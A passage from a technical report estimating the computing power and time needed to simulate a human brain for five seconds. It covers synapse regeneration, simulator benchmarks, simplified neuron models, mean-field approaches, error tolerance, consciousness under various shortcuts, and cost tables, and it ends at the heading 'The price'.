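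CerebroSim combines regeneration with a more compact index. A standard index gives each process an entry for every neuron in the brain. At 8 bytes per entry, that would take 688 gigabytes per process, while a LineShine node has 576 gigabytes for all 16 of its processes. Most of these entries would be empty, because each process holds about 340 million synapses and so can receive spikes from at most 0.4% of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Dropping the empty entries reduced memory use to 65.0% of the original, and regenerating the synapses brought it to 21.8%. Feng and colleagues measured these savings on a model with 0.78% of the brain's regions. The index should save more in a whole brain, where a larger share of the entries are empty.

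Regenerating synapses adds little arithmetic. CerebroSim's random number generator can perform up to 112 billion operations per second on each core. If regenerating a synapse takes 100 operations, 10^14 synaptic events require 10^16 operations. At the generator's peak rate, the 11.2 million cores in the full run could perform them in less than a hundredth of a second.

Regenerating connections from a seed doesn't work for a scan of a particular person's brain, because a random number generator didn't produce those connections. A 64-bit seed can produce only about 2 × 10^19 networks, a tiny fraction of the ways to wire 86 billion neurons, so the chance that one matches a given person's brain is practically zero. The simulation must instead store the target of each synapse. At 37 bits each, 10^14 targets take about 460 terabytes, not counting the weights. A program could compress this list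 somewhat, since neurons tend to connect to their neighbours, but not to the size of a seed.

Long-term learning causes a similar problem because each weight depends on the spikes that have passed through the synapse. Storing only the weights that have changed would save little, even in a five-second run. If neurons fire independently at one spike per second, more than 99% of them fire within five seconds, and each spike can change thousands of weights.

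Short-term changes are easier to combine with regeneration. In the Tsodyks-Markram model, the state of a synapse depends only on when the sending neuron fired. If all of a neuron's outgoing synapses recover at the same speed, the program can store one state for the neuron instead of thousands for its synapses. If they recover at different speeds, the program can regenerate those speeds from the seed and calculate each synapse's state from the neuron's recent spike times. A five-second simulation of a generic brain could therefore include short-term changes without storing its synapses.

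### Building the network faster

Golosio and colleagues' program stores its synapses, but it also benefits from generating them where it needs them. Each process builds its share of the network directly in GPU memory without exchanging messages with the others. It creates a stand-in for each neuron on another process that sends it spikes, then treats the stand-in's spikes like those of a local neuron.

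For the macaque model, this made creating connections 20 times faster within a process and 9 times faster between processes than in the program's older version. Golosio and colleagues report that construction as a whole became more than ten times faster, while the slowdown factor fell only slightly. A five-second simulation would take about 130 seconds in all, instead of 766. For a run this short, most of the time saved comes from faster construction.

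### Faster matrix multiplication

Some algorithms multiply large matrices with far fewer operations than the schoolbook method. They might apply to brain simulation, because all the synaptic weights can form a matrix with a row and a column for every neuron.

That matrix would have 7 × 10^21 entries, but only about one in 74 million would represent a synapse. An event-driven program skips the rest and multiplies the matrix by a list of spikes, not by another matrix. It can process spikes from several steps together only within the minimum delay, because later spikes depend on earlier ones. Even the fastest general algorithm has to read all 7 × 10^21 entries, while the event-driven program handles only 10^14 synaptic events per second of biological time. Faster multiplication also does not reduce the memory needed, and Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory capacity and the links between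 processors as the main hardware bottlenecks in simulating mammalian brains.

### The microcircuit benchmark

When Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published their microcircuit in 2014, one second of its activity took several minutes to simulate. Plesser and colleagues report that the model now runs on laptops. Its neurons, synapses and 0.1-millisecond steps have stayed the same, so its run times since then show how much faster simulators have become. The table includes results on FPGAs (chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure for a particular task) and on SpiNNaker (a University of Manchester machine made of many small, low-power processors). A slowdown factor below 1 means the simulation runs faster than real time.

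| Year | Simulator and hardware | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 20 |
| 2018 | NEST, 24 processors | 2.5 |
| 2018 | GeNN, 1 V100 GPU | 1.8 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1.0 |
| 2021 | GeNN, 1 Titan RTX GPU | 0.70 |
| 2022 | NEST, 4 processors | 0.53 |
| 2022 | IBM INC-3000, several hundred FPGAs | 0.25 |
| 2023 | GeNN, 1 RTX 4090 GPU | 0.27 |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 FPGAs | 0.05 |
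| 2026 | NeuroRing, 2 FPGAs | 0.83 |

SpiNNaker is the clearest example of a gain from software, because its chips did not change between 2018 and 2019. The first team had to slow the machine down because of how it had distributed the neurons across the processors. Senk and colleagues attribute the later improvement to software alone, but their table lists twice as many boards for the second run. If doubling the boards doubled the speed, better software made the program about ten times faster.

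For GPUs, newer hardware explains most of the improvement. Halving the size of a chip's features makes room for about four times as many transistors, so a program that can use them all should have a quarter of the slowdown factor. The V100 has a nominal feature size of 12 nanometres and the RTX 4090 has 5, so the expected speedup is 5.8 times. GeNN ran 6.8 times faster on the newer chip. Software made a smaller difference. On the RTX 4090, a GPU version of NEST had a slowdown factor of 0.39, compared with GeNN's 0.27, though the two runs also used different kinds of background input to the network.

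The causes of NEST's improvement on ordinary processors are harder to separate. In 2018, its most energy-efficient run used six processors and ran 4.6 times slower than real time, which is about 27 processor-seconds for each simulated second. In 2022, two newer processors needed 1.3 processor-seconds, about 20 times less. Smaller transistors should account for a factor of ten. The remaining factor of two may come from better software, or from running on one computer instead of three. Senk and colleagues could not fully separate the causes either, partly because old versions of the software are hard to run on new machines. Future comparisons may be easier, because EBRAINS's *NEST in the New SPEC Benchmark Suite* (2026) reports that an industry group has added NEST to its standard set of programs for testing processors.

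Specialised hardware has performed better than expected from its transistor size. SpiNNaker reached real time with 130-nanometre chips, which were much older technology than the chips in competing GPUs. The two FPGA systems from 2022 and 2023 both used 28-nanometre chips, but the newer one was five times faster with far fewer chips, largely because of its custom communication network.

FPGAs can move data directly from one stage of the calculation to the next, without the pauses that general-purpose chips need between tasks. *NeuroRing* (Al Hafiz and Podobas, 2026) connects processing cores in a ring that carries spikes in both directions. Each core sends spikes to its nearest targets first and calculates while messages are still travelling. The design uses 8 bytes per synapse, half the 16 assumed for a whole brain, partly because its 22-bit addresses distinguish only about 4 million neurons.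 A human brain needs 37-bit addresses.

On a GPU, by contrast, the time taken to start each task limits the speed, however fast the arithmetic is. GeNN starts four tasks on the GPU in each step of the microcircuit, and each start takes at least 2.5 microseconds on one system tested. The four starts therefore take at least 10 microseconds for every 100 microseconds of biological time, so the slowdown factor cannot fall much below 0.1. Senk and colleagues consider 0.01 plausible for future FPGAs or SpiNNaker chips, but think conventional processors would need much better algorithms even to reach 0.1.

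BrainScaleS, a system with a separate analogue circuit for each neuron, runs 10,000 times faster than real time, but its wafer-sized chip can hold only a reduced version of the microcircuit. It also uses about 12 billionths of a joule per synaptic event, at least 10,000 times as much as a real brain.

The benchmark measures how fast the network runs, excluding the time to build it. To check that two simulators agree, developers compare the firing rates, the irregularity of the gaps between spikes, and the correlations between neurons. Requiring identical spikes would be too strict, because tiny rounding errors can eventually change the timing of individual spikes in a network this complex. But the statistical test cannot detect some important changes. Senk and colleagues cite a study in which the correlations stayed the same after the researchers replaced all the synaptic weights in a population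 with their average. If a person's memories depend on individual weights, a simulator could lose those memories and still pass the test.

The microcircuit's speed is also a poor guide to how fast a simulation of a much larger brain would run. A brain with 10^14 synapses has as many synapses as 330,000 microcircuits. The macaque model connects 32 patches of cortex based on the microcircuit, and it ran 15 times slower than real time with one patch on each of 32 V100 GPUs. A single microcircuit on one V100 ran 1.8 times slower than real time. Part of the difference arises because each macaque patch has about 2.5 times as many synapses, and the two models also ran on different simulators. Much of the rest probably comes from exchanging spikes between GPUs and waiting for the busiest patch.

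## Simplified models that cost less, and what they may lose

Even with event-driven synapses, a brain model with 1,000 compartments per neuron needs about 10^20 FLOP/s. To get much lower, a modeller has to replace each neuron or group of neurons with a simpler model that behaves almost the same way. How closely the simpler model must match the original depends on what the simulation is for.

### Fewer compartments

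A signal weakens as it travels along a dendrite, so a synapse far out on a branch affects the cell body less than one close by. *An efficient analytical reduction of detailed nonlinear neuron models* (Amsalem, Eyal and colleagues, 2020) presents Neuron_Reduce, a program that uses this fact to simplify a model neuron. It replaces each dendrite that leaves the cell body, along with all its branches, with a single unbranched cylinder. It sets the cylinder's length and diameter so that a current at the far end changes the voltage at the cell body as much as the same current at the dendrite's most remote tip did, and a current at the near end meets the same resistance as before. The program then moves every synapse and ion channel to the point on the cylinder where it has the same effect on the cell body as before. Synapses that end up in the same compartment share one set of equations but keep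 their own spike times.

Amsalem and colleagues tested the method on a model of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, reducing it from 642 compartments to 50. With 10,000 synapses, simulating 50 seconds of activity took 68.7 seconds instead of 2,906, a 42-fold speed-up, and models with more synapses ran up to 250 times faster. The reduced cell fired 11.3 times per second, compared with 11.8 for the original. Their spikes scored 0.8 on a measure of how well they coincided, where 1 is a perfect match. The reduced cell also reproduced a calcium spike in the upper dendrite that turns one output spike into a burst.

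The match was poor when the synapses had NMDA receptors and the cell fired fewer than about 7 spikes per second. NMDA receptors pass more current when the surrounding membrane is already excited, so their effect depends on local conditions in the dendrite, which the cylinder does not reproduce exactly. This is a serious problem for a brain simulation, because these receptors are common in the cortex and average firing rates are probably below 2 spikes per second. The method also averages the voltages of all the branches that share a compartment, so a spike confined to one small branch disappears. Amsalem and colleagues recommend modelling the full tree if such events matter.

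*Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (Beck, Deistler and colleagues, 2026) reduced a 154-compartment cell to one compartment. A small neural network calculates the current that the missing dendrites would have exchanged with the cell body. The hybrid ran up to ten times faster and stayed accurate for stimuli twice as long as those in its training data, which came entirely from simulations. But the network's only inputs are the cell body's voltage and two hidden variables, so in this form it cannot account for which branch a spike arrives on. A brain simulation would need to include that information.

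### Neural networks that imitate neurons

A more radical approach is to ignore the cell's internal equations and learn only how its inputs map to its outputs. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) simulated a detailed layer 5 cell with random input spikes, recorded its voltage and output spikes, and trained artificial neural networks to predict both millisecond by millisecond. A network with a single hidden unit was enough for an integrate-and-fire neuron, but the layer 5 cell needed seven layers with 128 channels each. When the researchers removed the cell's NMDA receptors, one layer of 128 units did equally well, so these receptors account for most of the difficulty here too. The version published in 2021 gives a range of five to eight layers and reports that the network also worked well on inputs very unlike its training data.

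The seven-layer network explained 94.6% of the variation in voltage. Its AUC for predicting spikes was 0.991, which means that, given one random millisecond with a spike and one without, it had a 99.1% chance of rating the first as more likely to contain a spike. A network with a high AUC can still predict more false spikes than real ones, because spikes are rare. If a neuron fires once per second and a network wrongly predicts a spike in 0.2% of the 999 silent milliseconds, it would produce about two false spikes for every real one, although some of these might be real spikes predicted a millisecond early or late.

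Beniaguev and colleagues also gave their network only correct input. In a brain simulation, its input would come from other imitated neurons, each making its own mistakes. *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons* (Oláh, Pedersen and Rowan, 2022) tests a related problem, in which a network's own mistakes become part of its input. The network predicts a cell's next voltage from the previous 64 milliseconds of voltages and synaptic input. When it was given a layer 5 cell's true past voltages, its predictions had a correlation of 0.999 with the correct values. When it worked from its own predictions, only 68% of its spikes matched real ones, and it missed a third of the real spikes.

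Oláh and colleagues simulated 250 milliseconds of activity in a network of 150 layer 5 cells in 21 seconds, while the NEURON simulator took 54.7 hours for 150 unconnected cells. This is a 9,300-fold speed-up, but it compares a GPU with a single ordinary processor, and the 54.7 hours appear to include a preparatory step that lets each cell settle. For one cell and 100 milliseconds of activity, NEURON took 2,080 seconds with this step and 186 without it. Even the lower figure is equivalent to 1,860 seconds per simulated second, compared with 58 for Amsalem and colleagues' detailed cell. The cells and computers differed, but the size of a speed-up clearly depends as much on the slow program as on the fast one.

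Absolute times are more informative. Oláh and colleagues put the time to simulate 100 milliseconds of activity in 5,000 unconnected cells at 12 seconds on a GPU, or 0.033 GPU-hours per simulated second. At that rate, the cortex's 16 billion neurons would need about 107,000 GPU-hours per simulated second, compared with 253 for the Fudan team's 86 billion point neurons. For a single point neuron, Oláh and colleagues' network was slower than NEURON when NEURON skipped the preparatory step.

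Learned substitutes have other limits. Oláah and colleagues' network advances in steps of 1 millisecond, which is too coarse for some fast processes, and allows only 200 synaptic sites per cell. *Multitask learning of a biophysically-detailed neuron model* describes networks that predict the voltage in every compartment, not just at the cell body. For 1,000 neurons, these networks ran about 100 times faster than the equations, but they failed to predict spikes, which makes them unsuitable for simulating connected neurons.

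Each of Oláh and colleagues' networks takes up to 24 hours to train on a GPU. Training a separate one for each cortical neuron could take almost 4 × 10^11 GPU-hours, so many neurons would have to share a network, and differences in their shapes would be lost. Recent work tries to avoid this by also giving a single network a description of the cell. *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (2026) extends such a method from one human neuron to a cell type, defined by the genes its cells use. It notes that earlier substitutes often needed retraining for new stimuli and that none had captured the full range of a cell's behaviour, especially near the firing threshold. A substitute may also fit only the conditions it was made for. According to *An in silico framework for dissecting the mechanistic origins*, the right form for a reduced neuron can depend on the state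 of the brain and the surrounding network.

### When the imitation needs more arithmetic than the original

Beniaguev and colleagues' network probably needs at least as much arithmetic as the equations it replaces. Carlsmith counted its multiplications for each millisecond. The first layer combines 1,278 inputs over 35 milliseconds in 128 channels, and each of the other six combines the 128 channels of the layer before:

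**first layer: 1,278 × 35 × 128 = 5.7 million**

**other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 = 3.4 million**

An addition follows each multiplication, so the imitation takes about 18 million FLOP per millisecond. A Hodgkin-Huxley compartment takes 1,200 FLOP per millisecond, so the cell model's 642 compartments take 770,000. On this count, the imitation requires 24 times as much arithmetic as the cell model.

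The count somewhat understates the arithmetic the equations need. The detailed cell has 12 kinds of ion channel in each dendritic compartment, while the Hodgkin-Huxley model has two and a leak. If the extra channels mean each step takes six times as much arithmetic, and the steps last 0.025 milliseconds instead of 0.1, the equations also take about 18 million FLOP per millisecond. With either count, less arithmetic can't explain the speed-up of "several orders of magnitude" that Beniaguev and colleagues measured. The likely reason is higher utilisation, because a neural network consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, which suit modern processors, and a program can apply the same weights to thousands of cells each time it reads them from memory.

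Beck and colleagues' hybrid seems to be a similar case. Its network has two layers of 512 units, which take about 530,000 FLOP per evaluation, while one step of 154 Hodgkin-Huxley compartments takes about 18,000 FLOP. The hybrid must be faster because it takes longer steps or uses the processor more efficiently.

A program could skip inputs that have just been silent. At one spike per second per input, this removes 99.9% of the first layer's computation and lowers the total to about 7 million FLOP per millisecond. Better network designs save far more. Beniaguev and colleagues had called the size of their network an upper bound, because training can easily miss a smaller network that works as well. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes a design with about 20 internal variables that fade at different speeds, like the voltages and chemical concentrations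 in a cell. This design reached the same spike accuracy with 53,000 adjustable parameters instead of about 10 million. A version that first adds up neighbouring inputs, as a dendritic branch does, needed only 8,000.

An argument by Dario Amodei, who advised Carlsmith's project, helps explain why so few are enough. Suppose a point neuron adds 1,000 inputs and applies one nonlinear function to the sum. At 1 FLOP per addition and 10 for the function, this takes 1,010 FLOP. If ten branches each add 100 inputs and apply their own function before the cell body combines the results, the total rises only to 1,120. Because a dendrite is a tree, it cannot have more branch points than inputs, so the total can reach at most about 11 times that of the point neuron.

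The next table gives the estimated arithmetic needed to simulate one layer 5 cell and a cortex made entirely of such cells. The estimates for all the trained networks except the first are based on an assumed 2 FLOP per parameter per millisecond.

| Model of the cell | FLOP per millisecond | FLOP/s for 16 billion cells | Spike accuracy (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 642 Hodgkin-Huxley compartments | 770,000 | 1.2 × 10^19 | the standard |
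| 50 compartments | 60,000 | 9.6 × 10^17 | other measure used |
| Seven-layer network | 18 million | 2.9 × 10^20 | 0.991 |
| Spieler and colleagues, 53,000 parameters | 106,000 | 1.7 × 10^18 | about 0.991 |
| Spieler and colleagues, 8,000 parameters | 16,000 | 2.6 × 10^17 | about 0.991 |
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 40 | 6.4 × 10^14 | 0.912 |

The smallest of the accurate networks needs about a fiftieth of the arithmetic of the compartmental model, and 400 times as much as an integrate-and-fire neuron. It works only if the modeller knows which inputs are neighbours on the same branch, and accuracy fell when Spieler and colleagues ignored that order. They also note that the network's parameters do not correspond to mechanisms in the cell. Both groups trained their networks on simulations of one type of cell, so other types may need larger networks. Accuracy was measured against those simulations,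 which may differ from a real neuron.

### Replacing populations with averages

Mean-field models stop representing single neurons. A modeller divides the brain into populations and writes an equation for the average activity of each one. In a common form, the average firing rate r of a population changes according to

**τ × dr/dt = −r + F(w × r + input)**

F gives the firing rate that a typical neuron in the population would settle at for a given input, w is how strongly the population excites or inhibits itself, and τ sets how fast the population responds. The input includes the rates of other populations, each multiplied by the strength of its connection. The modeller can derive F from a single-neuron model by assuming that all neurons in a population receive statistically similar input.

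Davison and Appukuttan (2022) write in *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry* that one equation in a model of neuron populations can stand for hundreds of thousands or millions of neurons, and that an ordinary desktop computer can solve the equations for a whole brain. A rough estimate is consistent with this. Dividing the brain into groups of 100,000 neurons gives 860,000 populations. If each population has 1,000 connections, and each connection takes 2 FLOP per step at 1,000 steps per second, the model needs 1.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about 10,000 times less than the 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s for integrate-and-fire neurons with event-driven synapses.

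A model that tracks only a population's average firing rate works well when neurons fire independently. If 100,000 neurons each fire once per second, they produce about 1,000 spikes in 10 milliseconds, and chance typically changes that number by only 3%. When neurons synchronise, the fluctuations can be far larger and the model fails. The model also represents two patterns of activity identically if they have the same average, such as when 1,000 neurons fire at the sight of a friend's face and a different 1,000 in the same population fire at the sight of a stranger's.

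Modellers usually compare mean-field models with signals that are themselves averages, such as brain scans or electrical recordings from the scalp. The Fudan team tested its simulation this way, finding a 0.93 correlation with a scan of a resting brain, and a mean-field model might have passed that test too. Mean-field models may be most useful for parts of the brain that only need to supply realistic signals to the rest. A mean-field cerebellum, for example, would add almost nothing to C and would disturb the other regions less than leaving the cerebellum out.

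### How much error is acceptable

Matching individual spikes is the strictest test of a simplified model. But a real neuron does not respond identically to a repeated stimulus, so researchers often judge a model against the neuron's own consistency. Carlsmith cites a two-compartment model of a layer 5 cell that predicted about 50% of the spikes in a laboratory recording, or 72% after dividing by the cell's own reliability. In the salamander retina, a network's predictions correlated with the recorded responses at more than 0.7, close to the retina's own reliability of 0.8.

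This correction assumes that the variation between trials is noise. Some of it may instead reflect changes in the rest of the brain that the experimenter did not measure, such as shifts in attention. A model could miss something important and still score well. Some errors also matter more than others. Stephen Baccus, who studies the retina, told Carlsmith that overall correlations do not account for what a signal means, so a model might score well and still fail to detect a tiger hiding in the bushes.

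Population statistics, such as average firing rates and correlations between neurons, are easier to match, but they can be misleading. Carlsmith compares matching them to predicting a conversation's volume, common sounds and turn-taking without being able to produce a meaningful sentence.

A third standard for a simplified model is whether it reproduces behaviour. About 30 neurons in a crab's stomach produce rhythms that control its muscles. A 2004 study simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of this circuit and found that very different cell properties and synaptic strengths could produce similar rhythms. A model can therefore reproduce the stomach's movements and still be wrong about its neurons. Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, says the neurons' biophysical mechanisms also help it change smoothly from one rhythm to another, which most models cannot reproduce.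 Zanichelli and colleagues want tests of brain emulations to include behaviour and responses to controlled disturbances as well as predictions of activity. A five-second simulation of someone lying still would produce hardly any behaviour to compare, so responses to disturbances would matter more.

Sandberg and Bostrom propose tolerating errors smaller than the brain's own noise. Brains keep working although random events in their cells shift the timing of spikes, so a similar disturbance from a simplified model should be harmless. But noise pushes a neuron sometimes towards firing and sometimes away from it, while a simplified model may err in the same direction every time. Amsalem and colleagues' reduced cell fired about 4% too slowly. If every neuron in a network had this fault and received 90% of its input from the others, each one's lower rate would reduce the others' input, and in a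 simple linear model the average rate would fall by about 29%. Inhibition would counteract some of this in a real network. Still, an error well below the noise in one cell can change the state of the whole brain, so the errors need to be unbiased as well as small.

### Chaos in a run of seconds

Neural networks can also amplify small, unbiased errors. Carlsmith cites a 2007 simulation in which Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman changed a single spike out of millions, and the network's firing completely reorganised within half a second.

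Suppose errors grow tenfold every 100 milliseconds. A rounding error of one part in 10^16, typical of 64-bit arithmetic, would then become as large as the signal after 1.6 seconds. Making a simplified neuron model a million times more accurate would delay its divergence from the original by only 0.6 seconds. In a network this sensitive, no simplified model could reproduce the original's spikes for five seconds.

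The simplified model therefore does not have to match every spike in a run of this length, but its activity should fall within the range produced by running the detailed model many times with slightly different noise. A run within that range meets Sandberg and Bostrom's standard. It might contain a different passing thought from the original run, but that would not make it less realistic. A drift into a seizure or deep sleep cannot be put down to chaos, because the detailed model would rarely do the same.

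Carlsmith sees this sensitivity as some evidence that the brain does not rely on very precise spike times, since it would otherwise be too fragile to cope with its own noise. If firing rates carry most of the information, models that need less computing power become more attractive. He guesses that rates are enough in many contexts but not all, and some senses do use timing to the millisecond or better.

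### Which shortcuts could preserve consciousness

If behaviour were all that mattered for consciousness, any shortcut that left behaviour unchanged would be acceptable. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine meant to refute the view that behaviour is all that matters for intelligence. It stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It answers as well as a person would, but only by looking things up, and Block concluded that it has no intelligence. Many people find it at least as hard to believe that the machine is conscious as that it is intelligent.

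Block's table would reduce C to nearly nothing, because a lookup takes almost no arithmetic, but nobody could build it. If five seconds of speech carry 250 bits of information, there are about 10^75 possible inputs, far more than there are atoms in the Earth. The table becomes practical only if the input is known in advance, because it then needs a single entry, a recording of the run. In five seconds, 86 billion neurons firing once per second produce 430 billion spikes. At 8 bytes each, these take up 3.4 terabytes, so a home computer could replay the run once a supercomputer had simulated it.

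Functionalists can reject both the table and the recording, because their view concerns a system's internal organisation as well as its behaviour. In a recording, no neuron's spike causes another's. But functionalists must also say how finely to describe the organisation. Under a very coarse description, a mean-field model would be equivalent to a person, while under a very fine one, a silicon copy that differed only in its chemistry would not be conscious, and perhaps neither would people whose neurons differ slightly from our own. Chalmers suggests describing a brain at the level of neurons.

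At that level, the program can work out what each neuron does by any method, including 50 compartments, a trained network or a small lookup table for each cell, provided that every neuron would send the right spikes in any situation. Existing substitutes do not meet this condition, though a better one could. The one that Oláh and colleagues tested missed a third of the spikes. Mean-field models cannot meet the condition because they do not represent separate neurons.

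Kanai and Ma's view requires the machine's own physical states to have the relevant causal structure, which suggests testing a model by interfering with it. Silencing one neuron in a network of learned substitutes affects the neurons it feeds, whereas deleting one neuron's spikes from a recording changes nothing else. A researcher can silence one branch of a dendrite in a compartment model but not in most learned substitutes, so these substitutes would lose the relevant structure if it extends inside neurons. Under IIT and Seth's biological view, none of these simplified models would be conscious on an ordinary computer, because even the full model would not be.

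| Shortcut | Behaviour is enough | Functionalism at the level of neurons | Causal structure must be kept | IIT or Seth, on an ordinary computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact algorithm | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the machine's states keep the structure | No |
| Fewer compartments | Yes | Yes, if the spikes are right | Only if the lost branches do not matter | No |
| Learned substitute for each neuron | Yes | Yes, if the spikes are right | Only if nothing inside the neuron matters | No |
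| Mean-field model | Yes, if behaviour is unchanged | No | No, if single neurons matter | No |
| Block's table | Yes | No | No | No |
| Recording | No, it can't respond to new input | No | No | No |

Using tables to replace single neurons but nothing larger needs a justification. If a table can replace one neuron, a slightly larger one could replace two neurons and the connections between them, then four, until one table replaced the whole brain. Behaviour would stay the same throughout, as it does in Chalmers's story of gradual replacement by chips, so his reasoning might seem to show that the final table is conscious. A functionalist can reply that the chips preserve the brain's organisation at every step, while each merger removes some of it. Experience could then fade along with the processes that make up a person's thinking, which is less strange than experience fading while those processes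 continue unchanged. Even if this reply is right, it is unclear which merger would first affect experience. A cautious modeller can keep a separate unit for every neuron in any region that might contribute to consciousness, which rules out mean-field models for those regions.

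## A full estimate for five seconds, its price, and forecasts of when

Every input to the formula T = C × t / (P × u) now has a value or a plausible range. The first two estimates below are for a simulation of a whole brain with 86 billion neurons and 10^14 synapses. Each neuron fires once per second on average, and the program advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds.

The machine is LineShine, with a peak of 2.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The GPU-hour estimates are for Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory and a peak of 67 teraFLOP/s for 64-bit matrix arithmetic.

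### Three brain models from start to finish

With event-driven synapses, integrate-and-fire neurons need 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or 8 × 10^16 FLOP for five seconds. Utilisation is harder to choose. CerebroSim reached 1.1% of peak, but that figure probably includes a lot of arithmetic that the neuron equations do not strictly require. The Fudan team's run reached about 0.03% when only the necessary arithmetic counts, as it does here. With communication methods like CerebroSim's, 0.05% seems achievable:

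**T = 8 × 10^16 / (2.74 × 10^18 × 0.0005) = 58 seconds**

Simulating the human brain with five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons takes 5.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s. These neurons also require more arithmetic per byte read, which raises utilisation. The mouse-cortex simulation on Fugaku used compartment neurons and reached about 1.5% of peak, so the estimate assumes 1% for the much larger human brain.

The far more detailed model is level 6 of Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, which tracks chemicals inside cells and needs 10^25 FLOP/s. Nobody has run anything like it. By the roadmap's figures, the program performs about 1,000 FLOP each time it updates a concentration. It should therefore spend much less time waiting for memory than the other models, so 10% utilisation is plausible.

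| | Point neurons | Five compartments | Cell chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations for five seconds | 8 × 10^16 FLOP | 2.9 × 10^18 FLOP | 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Assumed utilisation | 0.05% | 1% | 10% |
| Minimum memory | 1.6 petabytes | 2.8 petabytes | 1,000 petabytes |
| Time on LineShine | 58 seconds | 106 seconds | 5.8 years, if it fitted |
| Slowdown factor | 12 | 21 | 36 million |
| H100-hours | 660 | 1,200 | 2.1 billion |
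| H100s needed to hold it | 20,000 | 35,000 | 12.5 million |

The memory figures for point neurons are based on 16 bytes per synapse. The five-compartment model needs perhaps 12 more bytes per synapse to store the synapse's short-term state and the time of its last spike. The compartments themselves add only about 28 terabytes in total.

Five-compartment neurons need 36 times as much arithmetic as point neurons but take less than twice as long to simulate, because both simulations deliver the same spikes and wait for the same messages, which takes up nearly all the time in the point-neuron model. A modeller who has enough computing power for point neurons can therefore probably simulate neurons with a few compartments too.

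The cell-chemistry model would not run on LineShine, because it needs 77 times the machine's total memory. Updating the chemicals 100 times per second instead of 10,000 would cut the running time from 5.8 years to three weeks, but it would not reduce the memory the model needs.

The Fudan run provides a check on the point-neuron estimate. It took 253 GPU-hours per simulated second, with about a quarter of the synapses. By the team's own scaling, 10^14 synapses would take nearly 1,000 GPU-hours. An H100 has five times the memory and six times the peak speed of the team's GPUs, so this is equivalent to 160 to 200 H100-hours. The estimate above is 133 H100-hours per simulated second, so it may be slightly optimistic.

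All these times exclude starting and finishing a run. Those steps took CerebroSim at least nine minutes, several times longer than either of the two smaller models would take to simulate five seconds.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the five-compartment model's 1,200 H100-hours and changes one input at a time. For synapse numbers and firing rates, it uses the trends the Fudan team measured, because counting only arithmetic operations would miss most of the effect of changing these inputs.

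| Input | Range | H100-hours for five seconds | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of biological detail | Point neurons to cell chemistry | 660 to 2.1 billion | 3 million |
| Compartments per neuron | 1 to 1,000 | 250 to 230,000 | 900 |
| Utilisation | 10% to 0.1% | 120 to 12,000 | 100 |
| Synapse updates | On spikes only, or at every step | 1,200 to 22,000 | 18 |
| Time step | 0.1 to 0.01 milliseconds | 1,200 to 12,000 | 10 |
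| Number of synapses | 10^14 to 10^15 | 1,200 to 11,000 | 9 |
| Cerebellum | Left out or included | 240 to 1,200 | 5 |
| Spikes per neuron per second | 1 to 30 | 1,200 to 2,600 | 2.2 |
| Number of neurons | 61 to 99 billion | 850 to 1,400 | 1.6 |
| Extra time for settling | None to 2 seconds | 1,200 to 1,700 | 1.4 |

The level of detail affects the estimate more than all the other inputs combined, and it is the only input that better engineering cannot settle, because it depends on which parts of the biology matter. Of the inputs that don't change the model's equations, utilisation has the largest effect, and anyone with access to a large machine could measure it. The number of neurons, which people argue about most often, hardly affects the estimate.

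Some of these inputs affect each other. A program that updates every synapse at every step does more arithmetic but reads memory in order, so its utilisation would probably rise, and the real penalty would be less than 18-fold. More synapses per neuron also require more GPUs, which leads to more messages and more waiting.

### Common errors

The simplest mistake is to divide the number of operations by a machine's peak speed. The estimate for the five-compartment model on LineShine would then be about one second, nearly five times faster than real time, instead of 106 seconds. For point neurons, the error is a factor of 2,000.

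Mixing number formats can have a similar effect. An H100's peak is about 1,000 teraFLOP/s for 16-bit matrix multiplication, 15 times its 64-bit peak. The 1% utilisation is based on 64-bit peaks, so applying it to the 16-bit figure would wrongly reduce the five-compartment estimate from 1,200 H100-hours to 80. The 16-bit peak also depends on circuits that multiply dense matrices, an operation brain simulations rarely use.

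*Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), by Max Schons, who led the work on the 2025 State of Brain Emulation report, shows how easily this happens. Schons writes that a human simulation needs about 10 exaFLOP/s and 20,000 GPUs. Each GPU would have to deliver 500 teraFLOP/s, which an H100 can approach only with 16-bit matrix multiplication. At 67 teraFLOP/s each, 20,000 H100s have a combined peak of 1.3 exaFLOP/s. The number of GPUs is still sensible because together they hold 1.6 petabytes, and Schons does warn that they would spend most of their time moving data.

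People can also count an algorithmic saving twice. The figure of 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s for point neurons already includes the 640-fold saving from event-driven synapses. Applying that saving again would give 2.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and about one H100-hour for the five seconds. The Fudan program was also event-driven at its synapses, so dividing its measured 253 GPU-hours by 640 would be the same mistake.

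Scaling up a small network in proportion to its size also gives too low an estimate. One V100 ran the microcircuit benchmark 1.8 times slower than real time. A brain has as many synapses as 330,000 of these microcircuits, so this method gives 165 V100-hours per simulated second. Scaling up the macaque model, which ran on 32 V100s, gives a higher estimate of 550 V100-hours because it includes some of the time that GPUs spend waiting for one another. That estimate is still an extrapolation by a factor of about 4,000.

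When Feng and colleagues increased the number of nodes running the whole-brain model from 4,608 to 18,432, they got 94% of the ideal gain, compared with 71% for the half-brain model on the same number of nodes. A scaling figure measured on one size of network therefore doesn't apply to another.

### The price

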